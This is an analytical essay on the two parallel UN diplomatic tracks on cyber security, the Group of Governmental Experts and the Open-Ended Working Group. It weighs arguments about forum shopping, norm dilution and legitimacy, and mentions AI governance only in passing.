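# Parallel UN tracks on cyber and space security, and what they teach about governing AI

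## How the UN came to have two groups on cyber security

From 2019 to 2021, the United Nations ran two diplomatic groups on how states behave towards each other in cyberspace. The United States and its allies had asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which officials from 25 states met in private. Russia had asked for an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which every member state could join. The UN General Assembly agreed to both in December 2018, seventeen days apart, and gave them nearly the same list of topics. A single permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over the work in 2026.

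A track is a formal diplomatic process with its own mandate, members and reporting date. Tracks are parallel when they work on largely the same questions at the same time. Diplomats and scholars disagree about the effects of the parallel cyber tracks. Some argue that the tracks let states pick the forum that suited them and put hard-won rules at risk. Others argue that the rivalry brought many more governments to accept those rules. Rival UN processes on outer space security followed a similar course, and states now have several overlapping processes on artificial intelligence, so the disagreement is relevant to choices governments are making today.

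### Two kinds of group

Both kinds of group begin in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, on which every member state sits. In the autumn, one or more states submit a draft resolution there. The committee approves it, with or without a vote, and the full Assembly decides some weeks later. If the sponsors want a group, they include a paragraph setting out the group's topics and the Assembly session at which it must report. The Assembly creates a GGE by asking the Secretary-General to study a subject with the help of experts, and an OEWG by convening its own members. Neither requires unanimity, so a majority can create a group that dozens of states oppose. The Assembly can also approve two competing drafts in the same month.

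The Secretary-General chooses which states sit on a GGE, from suggestions by the UN's disarmament office. Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues (2025), in *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations*, list the criteria as geographical and political balance, a demonstrated interest in the topic, and how often a state has served on other expert groups. Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), who was Estonia's expert on the last cyber GGE, writes in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* that the five permanent members of the Security Council have sat on every one, and that other governments competed intensely for the remaining seats. The early groups included some academics, military officers and technical specialists, but by 2019 almost all the "experts" were senior diplomats or civil servants. A cyber GGE typically held four week-long meetings behind closed doors,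 in New York and Geneva.

In "open-ended working group", "open-ended" means that any state may attend and speak, not that the group runs indefinitely. The cyber OEWG deliberated in public, and governments could publish their submissions to it. Its mandate also allowed it to meet companies, academics and non-governmental organisations if voluntary contributions paid for the meetings.

Both formats work by consensus, which means a report is adopted only if no one formally objects. One member out of 25 can therefore block a GGE report, and one state out of 193 can block an OEWG report. Both groups report to the General Assembly, and their findings and recommendations are not legally binding. A report gains weight when the Assembly endorses it and calls on all states to be guided by it. If a single member objects, the group has no agreed text to send to the Assembly, however much the other members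 have agreed on.

### The expert groups up to 2015

Russia brought the subject to the First Committee in 1998, with a draft resolution that the Assembly adopted without a vote. Tiirmaa-Klaar traces the initiative to Russia's recognition that the United States dominated information technology, as the 1991 Gulf War had shown. Russia wanted legally binding rules from early on, while other states preferred voluntary ones. *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, describes this difference as one of the lasting disputes within the expert groups.

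The first GGE, which had 15 members and met in 2004 and 2005, also debated whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it, according to a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2019). Russia and China have tended to treat political content as a possible security threat, while Western governments have feared that a UN text taking that view would give cover to censorship. The group produced no consensus report.

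Cyberattacks then made the topic more urgent. In 2007, during a dispute between Estonia and Russia over a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian banks, media outlets and government bodies with traffic. Similar attacks accompanied the war between Russia and Georgia in 2008. A second group of 15, chaired by the Russian diplomat Andrey Krutskikh, agreed a short report in 2010 that recommended further dialogue. The third, with an Australian chair, agreed in 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, but left open how it applies.

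The fourth group had 20 members, among them the United States, Russia and China. In its report the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) set out 11 norms, that is, voluntary standards of state behaviour. The texts are in paragraph 13, which ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021) reproduces. In brief, states should:

1. cooperate to make the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs) more stable and secure;
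2. weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
4. exchange information and help each other prosecute terrorist and criminal use;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
6. not damage critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, in breach of their legal obligations;
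7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure comes under attack;
9. keep supply chains trustworthy and curb the spread of malicious tools;
10. encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities;
11. not harm other states' computer emergency response teams, nor use their own for attacks.

In December 2015 the Assembly unanimously called on all members to be guided by the report. The agreed framework consists of the norms, the finding on international law, and the recommendations on confidence-building and capacity-building. Confidence-building measures, such as points of contact, lower the risk that one state misreads another, while capacity-building helps states with less expertise. Diplomats call the framework the *acquis*, a word that EU delegations brought from Brussels.

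The UN Group of Governmental Experts reached consensus in 2015 partly by leaving disputed terms about self-defence and the law of war out of its text. The group noted states' "inherent right" to take measures consistent with international law, but did not use the words "self-defence". It mentioned the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, but did not name the body of law they belong to, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, one expert had argued that citing the law of war would legitimise the military use of cyberspace, a position long associated with China.

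### The failure of 2017

The fifth group began in August 2016 with 25 members, most of whom saw their task as explaining how to put the norms into practice. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017), the group's chair, Karsten Geier of Germany, described a good deal of convergence on procedures for one state to notify another of an incident, templates for grading an incident's severity, contact points and training. The members could not agree on some aspects of how international law applies, or on what the group should recommend for the future. The scheduled talks ended on 23 June 2017 without a report. Geier kept trying for weeks, proposing an extra informal meeting and terms for a compromise. The overwhelming majority of the experts could accept the terms, but the group needed consensus.

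Because a GGE meets in private, the fullest accounts of the dispute come from people who took part in it. *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* (2021) points out that the American and Cuban experts both published statements, contrary to diplomatic custom. The dispute was about three bodies of law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself by force against an armed attack. The law on countermeasures lets a state respond to a wrongful act with otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to make the wrongdoer stop. The law of war limits what anyone may do once fighting has begun.

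In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, the US expert Michele Markoff (2017) said she had sought clear statements that all three apply. She argued that law restrains states because, if they know which responses to a cyberattack are lawful, they can predict one another's behavior, and a victim knows where its own response must stop. She said a report that focused on peaceful settlement and left out lawful responses would neither deter attackers nor promote stability. She accused unnamed participants of wanting to retreat from earlier reports, and concluded that they believed their states were free to act in cyberspace without limits.

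Her opponents saw the same provisions as a licence to use force. The Cuban expert spoke of legitimising cyber war. According to *Back to Square One?*, a paper from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Krutskikh argued for Russia that self-defence is an exception to the ban on force, and that a permissive system of self-defence and countermeasures should not come before reliable means of establishing who carried out an attack. This concern has substance, because a right to hit back is dangerous when the victim may have the wrong culprit. But it is an argument for a high standard of proof rather than for silence about the law, and the 2013 and 2015 groups had already accepted that the Charter applies. Allison Pytlak observes in a 2019 review of the UN talks that, at the time of those groups' reports, no state seemed to doubt that self-defence would cover a cyber operation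 grave enough to count as an armed attack. She also thinks the debate reflects the members' unequal capabilities. A state with strong cyber and conventional forces has more to gain from a recognised right to respond than a state without them.

Tiirmaa-Klaar names Russian interference in the 2016 US election as a central cause, because it had soured relations between Russia and the United States, whose experts usually set the tone of the group.

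In his briefing, Geier also doubted the format of the group he had just chaired. He suggested that, with 25 members, it might have become too large for truly informal exchange while remaining too small to represent the UN's membership. He named an open-ended working group among the alternatives under discussion. The Assembly could not agree on any successor that autumn, and passed only a one-sentence decision to keep the item on its agenda for 2018.

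### Two resolutions

When the First Committee met again in October 2018, Russia, the traditional sponsor of the annual cyber resolution, proposed a text with new material. According to Pytlak, the first version still provided for a GGE, but the norms the group was to discuss included points from a code of conduct by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes Russia, China and several Central Asian states. Many governments regarded that code as a threat to human rights online. Russia's redraft removed those points and replaced the GGE with an open-ended group. The United States proposed its own resolution for the first time, which followed the style of earlier consensus texts and provided for a new GGE. It had 36 sponsors, most of them European, with only Malawi from Africa and none from Latin America.

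The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups* reports how each side explained its position at the committee's final meeting. The Russian delegate wanted to consign "club agreements" to history. He said that every state had a right to take part in negotiations on information security, and that any format excluding some of them was a Western attempt to give an illusion of inclusivity while shutting out unwelcome opinions. The American delegate objected that the text imposed an unacceptable list of norms, picked selectively from the earlier reports, and threatened to duplicate work within the UN. Canada's delegate said that the excerpts distorted the reports' meaning and that he had hoped for a single resolution.

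The complaint about the list can be checked against the resolution that passed, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (resolution 73/27, 2018). It contains 13 rules, including all 11 from the 2015 report in some form. The number is higher because the resolution splits one norm in two and adds a rule on the role of companies and civil society. The additions inside existing norms were more contentious. Before the norm on weighing all the facts after an incident, the resolution adds a sentence saying that accusations against states should be substantiated, which is useful to a government that others often accuse. The preamble also reaffirms a right and duty of states to combat false or distorted news. Austria's delegate, speaking for the European Union, objected to the prominence of state sovereignty, which the EU thought would make it easier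 for governments to control what their citizens see online.

Many governments cared less about the wording than about who would write it. Only 20 of the 193 member states had written the 2015 norms, which were meant to guide them all. Iran's delegate objected that a new UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) would have the same mandate and the same selective membership as its predecessors. Algeria preferred a mechanism open to all. Belarus called the proposed group narrow and closed, and Venezuela called it restrictive. Egypt, which, unlike Iran, had a member in the 2016–17 GGE, raised a slightly different objection. Its delegate complained of "going around in circles," saying that certain states kept resisting any move to turn the experts' recommendations into firmer law and now proposed to spend an estimated $1.3 million on another group of the same kind.

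Supporters of the GGE had a partial answer. The UN General Assembly's *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2018), resolution 73/266, provided for consultations with regional bodies such as the African Union and for two informal two-day meetings at which any state could speak to the chair. Non-members could therefore give their views, but they had no vote on the result. Some of Russia's critics agreed that the process should be open. Japan's delegate, for example, criticized how the Russian text referred to past agreements but said that Japan supported an inclusive and open process.

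Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Bangladesh voted for both drafts and described the two groups as complementary or at least compatible. The Philippines also voted for both. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) found that most member states supported both resolutions when the Assembly adopted the Russian text by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12.

### The mandates side by side

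| | GGE (resolution 73/266) | OEWG (resolution 73/27) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 states | All member states |
| Shared topics | Threats and cooperative measures; norms; international law; confidence-building; capacity-building | The same five |
| Further tasks | An annex of national views on how international law applies | Changes to the norms, or new ones, if necessary; options for a regular UN dialogue; concepts for the security of global information systems |
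| First meeting | December 2019 | June 2019 (organisational); September 2019 (substantive) |
| Report due | Assembly session opening in autumn 2021 | Assembly session opening in autumn 2020 |
| Chair | Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil | Jürg Lauber, Switzerland |

*The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* contains the often-repeated estimate that the groups had a "90 per cent overlapping mandate" and a very different membership. The percentage is figurative, but the two operative paragraphs do overlap heavily. Both groups were to study existing and potential threats and possible cooperative measures against them, and to take up norms, confidence-building, capacity-building and the application of international law. Some phrases are identical because both sets of drafters had borrowed from the same earlier resolutions.

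The sponsors' aims diverged in the remaining tenth. The GGE was to proceed from the reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015 and promote their "effective implementation", which treats the norms as finished. The OEWG could "introduce changes to them or elaborate additional rules of behaviour". It could also consider a lasting UN forum for the subject, which the GGE was not explicitly asked to do. The annex was meant to keep the dispute of 2017 from wrecking another report. It let each government in the GGE state its own view of international law without the group having to agree on a common one. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, this worked only in part, because the annex was still among the last open questions when the negotiations ended.

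Choosing chairs from Brazil and Switzerland eased some of the suspicion between the camps. One secretariat served both groups, and the 25 states on the GGE could also sit in the OEWG. The pandemic then moved much of the work online and delayed the OEWG past its deadline. The OEWG adopted its report by consensus in March 2021 (Ponta, 2021, *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*). The GGE, chaired by Patriota, completed its report on 28 May, also by consensus (UN Group of Governmental Experts, 2021).

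## The case against two tracks: forum shopping and weaker norms

On 8 November 2018 the First Committee approved both the Russian and the American drafts. Almost at once, specialists in cyber diplomacy warned that the arrangement would work badly. Neither group had met yet, so they based their case on how diplomats work and on what had happened in other fields with overlapping forums.

### The warnings of 2018

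Alex Grigsby, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms* that only the countries with the largest missions in New York would have enough staff to follow both groups properly. A second group would also make it easy for states to go forum shopping, or choose whichever forum is most likely to give them the result they want. Grigsby thought the practice had already plagued other UN bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union. 193 states would also find it much harder to agree than 15 or 25 had. Segal (2018), in *Cyber Week in Review*, a bulletin from the same think tank, called consensus among that many states "a Herculean task".

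The double workload would fall on the smaller members of the GGE, which had to send people to both groups. The 168 states outside the GGE had hardly any extra meetings to cover, but they could not watch the experts at work. A delegate from a small state might hear a proposal in the OEWG without knowing that the experts had already rejected it.

Meyer (2018), a former Canadian diplomat, was more troubled by how the committee reached its decision. Sponsors of competing drafts normally use the remaining weeks of the session to merge them, because a text that the Assembly adopts without a vote carries more authority. This time they failed, leaving the UN with what Meyer called "two parallel and competing processes". He expected them to strain the UN's coherence as well as its capacity, since two bodies considering the same questions can give different answers. He also noticed that the Russian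 draft gave the OEWG something closer to a mandate to negotiate, whereas expert groups had a mandate to study.

Meyer also criticized the old format. Canada and five other Western states had defended the GGE as expert-led and nimble. Meyer replied that governments had for years filled the groups with foreign ministry officials, who repeated the positions their governments took everywhere else.

### Choosing a forum, changing the rules, founding a rival

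In international relations, a "regime" is the set of rules and institutions that govern an issue. Regime complexity exists when several regimes overlap and none ranks above the others. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium*, Alter, Meunier and colleagues (2007) studied how governments act in that situation and distinguished several strategies that people often lump together as forum shopping.

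A forum shopper, in the strict sense, wants a favourable decision on one matter and leaves the wider rules alone. Judith Kelley's paper in the symposium gives an example. Before Kenya's 1992 election, President Moi's government invited observers from the Commonwealth Secretariat, which it expected to be friendly, and refused the Carter Center, an American organisation. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, examined trade complaints, which a government can often file with a regional body or with the World Trade Organization (WTO), or not file at all. Busch argues that governments consider both where they are most likely to win and how far the precedent will reach, because a regional ruling affects a few trading partners and a WTO ruling affects all of them. By the same reasoning, a state might prefer a weaker text from the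 OEWG to a stronger one from the GGE, because the OEWG's text would carry the agreement of every UN member.

Regime shifting has the larger aim of changing the rules themselves. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how this worked for patents. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger protection abroad, but developing countries were asking for lower standards at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote. The United States and other rich countries therefore took the subject to the world trade talks, where a country that refused the patent rules would also lose the trade benefits. The talks produced the TRIPS agreement in 1994, and WIPO struggled to stay relevant.

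Developing countries then tried the same thing in reverse. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) describes how they turned to other bodies, including the World Health Organization, which they encouraged to weigh patents against public health. They cited the resulting statements at the WTO when they asked for exceptions.

In competitive regime creation, dissatisfied states set up a new forum to challenge an existing one. Morse and Keohane expect this only when the states cannot change the old forum from inside and have a credible alternative to it. The existing institution will normally adapt to a credible threat, but it may not if its defenders think the threat is a bluff or if a member with a veto would lose by the change.

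Much of this fits 2018. After the deadlock of 2017, a majority vote in the First Committee gave Russia an easy outside option. The American side adapted by adding consultations for non-members, but it kept the 25 seats. However, Morse and Keohane reserve their concept for conflict "between, not within, multilateral institutions", and exclude bodies that one institution creates from another. Both cyber groups belonged to the General Assembly, so the term fits only in the looser sense of a new forum set up against an old one. The difference matters in practice because no parent body could have ordered the WTO and the World Intellectual Property Organization to merge their work, whereas the Assembly could merge two of its own groups whenever enough members wanted it.

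Christina Davis, another contributor to Alter and colleagues, suspects that real opportunities for forum shopping are rarer than scholars think. But she also finds that a second forum can unintentionally weaken the first. Regional trade agreements settle the easier questions, leaving the WTO with the hard ones and fewer governments with a direct stake in solving them. Similarly, if the OEWG agreed on training and points of contact, the GGE might be left mainly with self-defence and the law of war, the subjects on which its talks failed in 2017.

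### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on bargaining. Suppose a state can pursue its aims in forum A or forum B, and gets nothing from a forum that fails to reach agreement. In A, there is a 20% chance of agreement on a text worth 10 to the state. In B, there is a 60% chance of agreement, but the text would be worth only 5.

- Expected value in A: 0.2 × 10 = 2
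- Expected value in B: 0.6 × 5 = 3

The state prefers B, although the text on offer there is half as good. Suppose the chair of A proposes a compromise that all the other members will accept and that is worth 2.5 to this state. If A were the only forum, the state should accept, because holding out for the ideal text is worth only 2. With B available, walking away is worth 3, so the state will refuse this compromise and any other in A worth less than 3. Four times out of ten, B will then fail too, and the state will get nothing instead of a certain 2.5.

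The problem is worse when two rivals each favour a different forum. Suppose the best compromise in forum A is worth 5 to them combined, and its wording decides how they share that value. If each expects 2 from holding out, some wording leaves both better off. But if each expects 3 from its own forum, they need 6 in total, and no wording can satisfy both. The critics feared something close to this in 2018, when the United States backed one group and Russia backed another.

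The example works only if agreeing in A spoils the state's chances in B. If the state can accept 2.5 in A and still pursue its preferred text in B, it has no reason to refuse. GGE members could also sit in the OEWG, so blocking the GGE made sense only for a government that expected a GGE report to settle a question it hoped to reopen in the OEWG.

It also depends on the other members of A being unable or unwilling to offer more. If they can raise the compromise from 2.5 to 3.5, the second forum changes the terms of the deal without preventing it. Morse and Keohane describe a case of this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council froze the assets of people it listed as linked to al-Qaeda, and those people had no proper way to contest it. Sweden complained in 2002, but this brought no real reform because critics had no other forum to turn to. In 2008 the European Court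 of Justice struck down the EU rules that carried out the sanctions, and the Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year. After another adverse judgment, the Security Council required consensus among its members to overrule the ombudsperson's advice to take someone off the list.

### Who gains when forums overlap

In the example, the advantage goes to whoever has the better alternative. Some scholars think that this will usually be a powerful state.

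Drezner (2009) argues in *The power and peril of international regime complexity* that institutions can restrain strong states because a single clear rule acts as a focal point. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it, so a breach stands out and damages the offender's reputation. Adding forums creates more rules, so each one stands out less. Governments also feel less bound by mandates that may conflict. Following and complying with all the rules takes more lawyers and technical staff, which large governments have and small ones lack. Drezner is sceptical even where weaker states seem to have used a second forum well. Developing countries won a public health exception to TRIPS in 2001, but the United States then wrote stricter patent rules into its bilateral trade agreements.

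Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, go further and argue that powerful states partly intend the fragmentation. They say that dividing the world's problems among narrow institutions stops weaker states from trading support on one issue for support on another. Blurred boundaries between the institutions make them hard to recombine, and because the result looks like an accident, no government has to answer for it. Their point about narrow institutions hardly applies to two cyber groups with the same five topics, but their point about responsibility applies better, since each sponsor could blame a failure on the other's group.

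This argument is hard to apply to the OEWG, because the great powers already had guaranteed seats on the expert groups and the second track gave seats to states that had none. The critics' best answer comes from Marconi and Greco (2025), who argue in *Regulating Cyberspace* that a seat does not bring equal influence. Smaller countries often cannot match the resources and expertise of larger ones, and experienced diplomats may know little about cyber security. That is a good reason to expect inequality inside the OEWG, but it does not show that small states would have had more influence with only a GGE, in which most of them had no seat.

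Justin Sherman and Mark Raymond are particularly concerned about Russia and China. In *The U.N. passed a Russia-backed cybercrime resolution*, written in 2019 after a committee voted in favour of a new cybercrime treaty, they describe "authoritarian multilateralism", the use of multilateral institutions, which many people assume are inherently liberal, for illiberal ends. They argue that Western scholars had assumed democracies have a built-in advantage in multilateral diplomacy, but that diplomacy runs on rules of procedure, which any government can learn to use well. On their account, the OEWG is an example. Russia and China correctly criticised the GGE for being closed, and built support for a forum in which they could draw on a growing number of governments that favour state control of the internet. Raymond and Sherman (2023) developed the idea further in *Authoritarian multilateralism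 in the global cyber regime complex*.

Their account explains well why an appeal to openness worked for governments that restrict speech at home, but it is weaker on what the majority could do next. No majority could outvote the United States or Estonia in a group that worked by consensus. The First Committee decided by majority vote, so any authoritarian advantage ought to show up more clearly in its resolutions than in the groups' reports. Many states voted for both drafts, which suggests that not every state that voted for the Russian draft shared Russia's aims.

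Flonk and Debre make a similar argument beyond cyber policy in *Hollow Multilateralism* (2025). They find that autocracies use liberal language to strip established rules of their content from within, and help shut non-state groups out of global institutions. If they are right, a weakened norm may look much like the original, and just counting how often a text mentions human rights or international law will not reveal the change.

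### How a second track could weaken a norm

The 11 norms of 2015 are voluntary, so they have force only to the extent that governments keep repeating them in the same words and treat departures from them as breaches. Norm dilution is the weakening of such a norm through deletion, vaguer wording or lower status. A second track could dilute the norms in three ways.

The OEWG was free to change the 2015 norms, which governments had agreed to as a package, accepting points they disliked because they liked others. Once the norms are open to change, every government can ask for a new concession in return for what it has already accepted. Governments that keep sponsoring the same proposal also get more chances to advance it. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Russia proposed versions of an information security treaty with China in 2011, with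 the Shanghai bloc in 2015, and with a handful of partners in 2023, when it put the proposal to the OEWG's successor.

Consensus gives existing norms some protection, which critics tend to leave out. One state can block the removal of an old norm just as it can block a new one, and if a group fails to agree, the 2015 text stands. Reopening the norms is most dangerous when the group succeeds, because its report may restate an old commitment in weaker terms and replace the earlier text as the one everyone cites.

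**Quoting selectively.** A General Assembly resolution needs only a majority, so consensus offers no such protection against it. When the Assembly adopted the Russian text in 2018, it created a second list of rules alongside the original in the 2015 report, with an added sentence on the need to substantiate accusations. Grigsby reports that the United States also objected to the text because it borrowed from a disputed 1981 resolution under which states have a duty to abstain from "hostile propaganda". A government accused of a cyberattack could now cite the 2018 list while its accuser cited the 2015 report, since both are UN documents.

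Alter and colleagues call it strategic inconsistency when a state deliberately creates a conflicting rule in a parallel forum to give itself more freedom to choose which rule to follow. Kelley's analysis of election monitoring records suggests how useful conflicting texts can be. In 56 cases between 1980 and 2004, one group of monitors denounced an election that another endorsed or described ambiguously. After Cambodia's 1998 vote, an American observer called it the "miracle of the Mekong", and Prime Minister Hun Sen used that isolated remark to support the country's bid to join ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc.

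**Drafting for 193 vetoes.** A draft that any state can block is less likely to pass in a larger group, which supports the critics' case. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each state independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a given draft. A group of 25 then has about a 78% chance of adopting it (0.99²⁵), and a group of 193 about a 14% chance (0.99¹⁹³). A chair who knows this will cut whatever might provoke an objection, or make it vague. Stephanie Hofmann's paper in the symposium describes similar vagueness in another setting. Clashes between Britain and France over whether NATO or the European Union should lead on defence left policies in both organisations vaguer than their drafters had intended.

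The arithmetic overstates the risk of deadlock, though, because states do not object independently of one another. They consult in regional groups, and a small state will seldom block a text alone. The governments most likely to block one, including the United States, Russia and China, were also in the GGE, which deadlocked in 2017 with only 25 members. Marconi and Greco still think that the OEWG's size held back progress. People they interviewed said that agreement was harder to negotiate there than in the GGE. The OEWG largely repeated earlier findings and moved unresolved points into a summary by its chair, which did not need the members' approval. Repeating earlier findings adds little, but it does not necessarily weaken them.

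### What the critics' claims predict

These arguments often appear together, but the evidence could support some and not others. Lower attendance by small states would not show whether norms had weakened, and norms could weaken for reasons other than forum shopping.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tracks divide attention | Small delegations attend or speak less once both groups are running | Participation grows despite the extra meetings |
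| States shop between forums | A state blocks an idea in one group and backs it in the other, or refuses a compromise because the other group exists | States take the same positions in both groups, and both groups agree reports |
| States shift regimes | Governments use wording from one group to change the rules in the other | Each group builds on the agreed framework and leaves the other's text alone |
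| A rival forum displaces the old one | The GGE loses its mandate or its authority to the OEWG against its supporters' wishes | Both sides agree to merge the work, or keep both groups for different tasks |
| Overlap favours powerful states | The best-staffed governments supply most of the wording that survives | Small states win provisions that great powers resisted |
| Authoritarian governments gain | Mandates and texts move towards state control of information, and outside organisations lose access | Human rights language survives intact, and access stays the same or widens |
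| Norms get weaker | A later text deletes, blurs or downgrades one of the 11 norms | Later texts repeat all 11 in full, with more states behind them |

Any such test should also compare the two tracks with the realistic alternative in 2018, which might have been a single group that one side boycotted, or no group at all. Critics tend to compare them with a single group that works. The second track also cannot have caused the disagreements that had already made the expert group fail in 2017.

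The answer may also depend on when one looks. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* accepts that setting one institution against another reduces what states gain from cooperation in the short run. That loss makes the challenge credible, because only states that care a great deal will accept it, and the defenders of the existing arrangement may then make concessions they would otherwise have refused. Two poor reports in 2021 would have fit both this theory and the critics' view. Over the following years, however, the critics expect the split to last or to end with weaker rules, while the signalling argument allows for a settlement that both camps prefer to the deadlock of 2017.

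## The case for two tracks: wider support and a division of labour

Defenders of the two tracks make three arguments. The first, about legitimacy, is that rules are more politically binding when every state has had a part in agreeing them. The second is that an open group can broaden support for the rules while a small group works out the detail. The third is that neither Russia nor the United States could accept the failure of its own group, so both became readier to compromise. Only the second and third arguments support having two tracks, because the legitimacy argument supports an open group whether or not a GGE runs beside it.

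### A first seat at the table

Jürg Lauber, the OEWG's chair, thought a group of 15 or 25 had made sense for drafting norms on a technical subject. But in an interview published as Digital Watch's *Where do negotiations take place* (2024), he argued that a closed group becomes counterproductive once many governments see it discussing matters that directly concern them, because sooner or later they will question its legitimacy. He saw the two parallel groups as a sign of transition from the closed format to the open one.

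Negotiating a report with the power to block it is a greater commitment than voting for a resolution that refers to one. Every state had already endorsed the norms through the Assembly's 2015 resolution, but a government that has negotiated a report on them cannot easily disown the norms later.

In *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection from the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel explains why this matters in practice. She describes UN diplomacy as building a system of references, in which a term gains weight each time states repeat it. France and Czechia have since cited breaches of the norms when publicly blaming others for cyber operations. The audience for such an accusation is largely third countries, which are more likely to take it seriously if they adopted the norm themselves.

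Most of those countries had never sat on an expert group. Tiirmaa-Klaar recalls that the GGE's members came to the OEWG's first substantive session, in September 2019, ready to defend the earlier reports, but hardly needed to. Newcomer after newcomer said that the OEWG would build on what the experts had agreed. In her view, they were happy to have a seat at last and did not want to look like "puppets" of Russia, which had proposed the group. Estonia's allies had at first suspected Russia's motives, so she had little reason to flatter the OEWG.

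The newcomers' conduct supports her account. In the first two sessions, a large majority of states worked from the 2015 wording of the norms rather than the list in the Russian resolution. In June 2019 Russia's representative proposed that the OEWG handle norms, confidence-building and assistance, and leave international law to the GGE. The other members did not accept this either, and both groups discussed all of these topics.

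Katherine Getao of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, traces the design of the OEWG to the GGE of 2016–17, whose chair had mentioned an open group as a possible successor. In Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG’s legacy*, she writes that countries from every continent chose to take part and that those new to the subject learned from it and built networks. She also credits the open format with encouraging work in regional bodies, including the African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS.

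The gain in legitimacy was limited. Every state could attend, but Ponta counts only 68 participating states at the report's adoption. The gain was also mostly among governments. Lauber was enthusiastic about an informal meeting in December 2019 where companies, academics and civil society groups exchanged ideas with diplomats, but states kept the vast majority of such organisations out of the OEWG's formal sessions (Mráz and Filipová, *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, 2026).

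### Why overlapping bodies might settle into separate roles

Critics argue that overlap tempts states to play one forum off against another. A more hopeful theory is that overlap gradually produces a division of labour that nobody planned, because many states belong to both forums and have to live with the combined result. If the two bodies adopt contradictory rules, a member of both cannot tell which rule its partners will follow, and it loses the benefits it hoped to get from either. So even states that disagree about which body should lead have a common interest in making the two compatible, and the division of labour develops as they adjust their actions in one forum to account for the effects on the other.

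The balance of power affects what kind of division emerges. When the camps behind the two bodies are evenly matched, neither can simply push the other's forum aside. According to the theory, they are then likely to develop a more elaborate arrangement than a split by topic, in which both bodies govern the same subject in different ways. The theory's supporters find this pattern in trade in genetically modified crops, where a biosafety treaty overlaps with World Trade Organization rules, and in the dispute over patents and public health, which critics of overlap cite as a case of regime shifting.

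The cyber groups met several of the theory's conditions, since they shared members and neither camp had been able to stop the other's resolution. But the theory describes a gradual process, and the two groups ran at the same time for less than two years. Any division of labour they achieved in that time probably came more from deliberate management than from this gradual process.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, defend loose sets of institutions on different grounds. They argue that a single treaty body is a monopoly. Governments concentrate their efforts on it and dismiss alternatives as distractions, while a few members can use its procedures to hold up changes. Kazakhstan, for example, wanted to take part in carbon trading and spent more than a decade trying to join the group of countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, but the protocol's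 procedures kept it out. Meanwhile, the World Bank was organising a large fund to reduce deforestation even though formal UN talks on the issue had stalled.

Keohane and Victor see two advantages in such a set. Different groups of states can adopt different rules for different problems, and one part can change without waiting for the rest. They do not claim that a set of institutions beats an ideal single one. Their comparison is with the single institution that governments could realistically agree on, and they accept that fragmentation can produce gridlock, extra vetoes and a race to the bottom through forum shopping. They therefore propose six criteria for judging the result:

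- coherence, meaning that the parts reinforce each other;
- accountability to states, organisations and the public;
- effectiveness, which requires both suitable rules and reasonable compliance;
- determinacy, meaning that a reader can readily tell what the rules require;
- sustainability, or the ability to survive political shocks;
- epistemic quality, which includes consistency with scientific knowledge and the capacity to revise the rules.

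Only part of the argument from climate policy applies to cyber security. The GGE had in effect been the only UN group on the subject, so when it failed in 2017 no other could continue the work. But climate policy covers many different problems, whereas the two cyber groups had the same five topics, so there was little to gain from fitting different rules to different problems. The OEWG also worked by consensus, so it added vetoes instead of avoiding them. The argument for trying two formats when nobody knows which will work still applies. The arrangement started badly on coherence and determinacy, because there were now two lists of norms.

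### The two chairs and the order of the reports

In practice, the groups divided the work by depth rather than by topic. Lauber spent much of the OEWG's early time on specialist presentations and questions, so that governments could learn about the subject before negotiating. He thought it made sense to keep the GGE going alongside it to "drill down deeper on the issues". Getao, who supports the open format, observes that its agenda and documents grew as more participants joined, and were less coherent than the experts' reports. This drawback of openness is a reason to keep a smaller group for detailed drafting.

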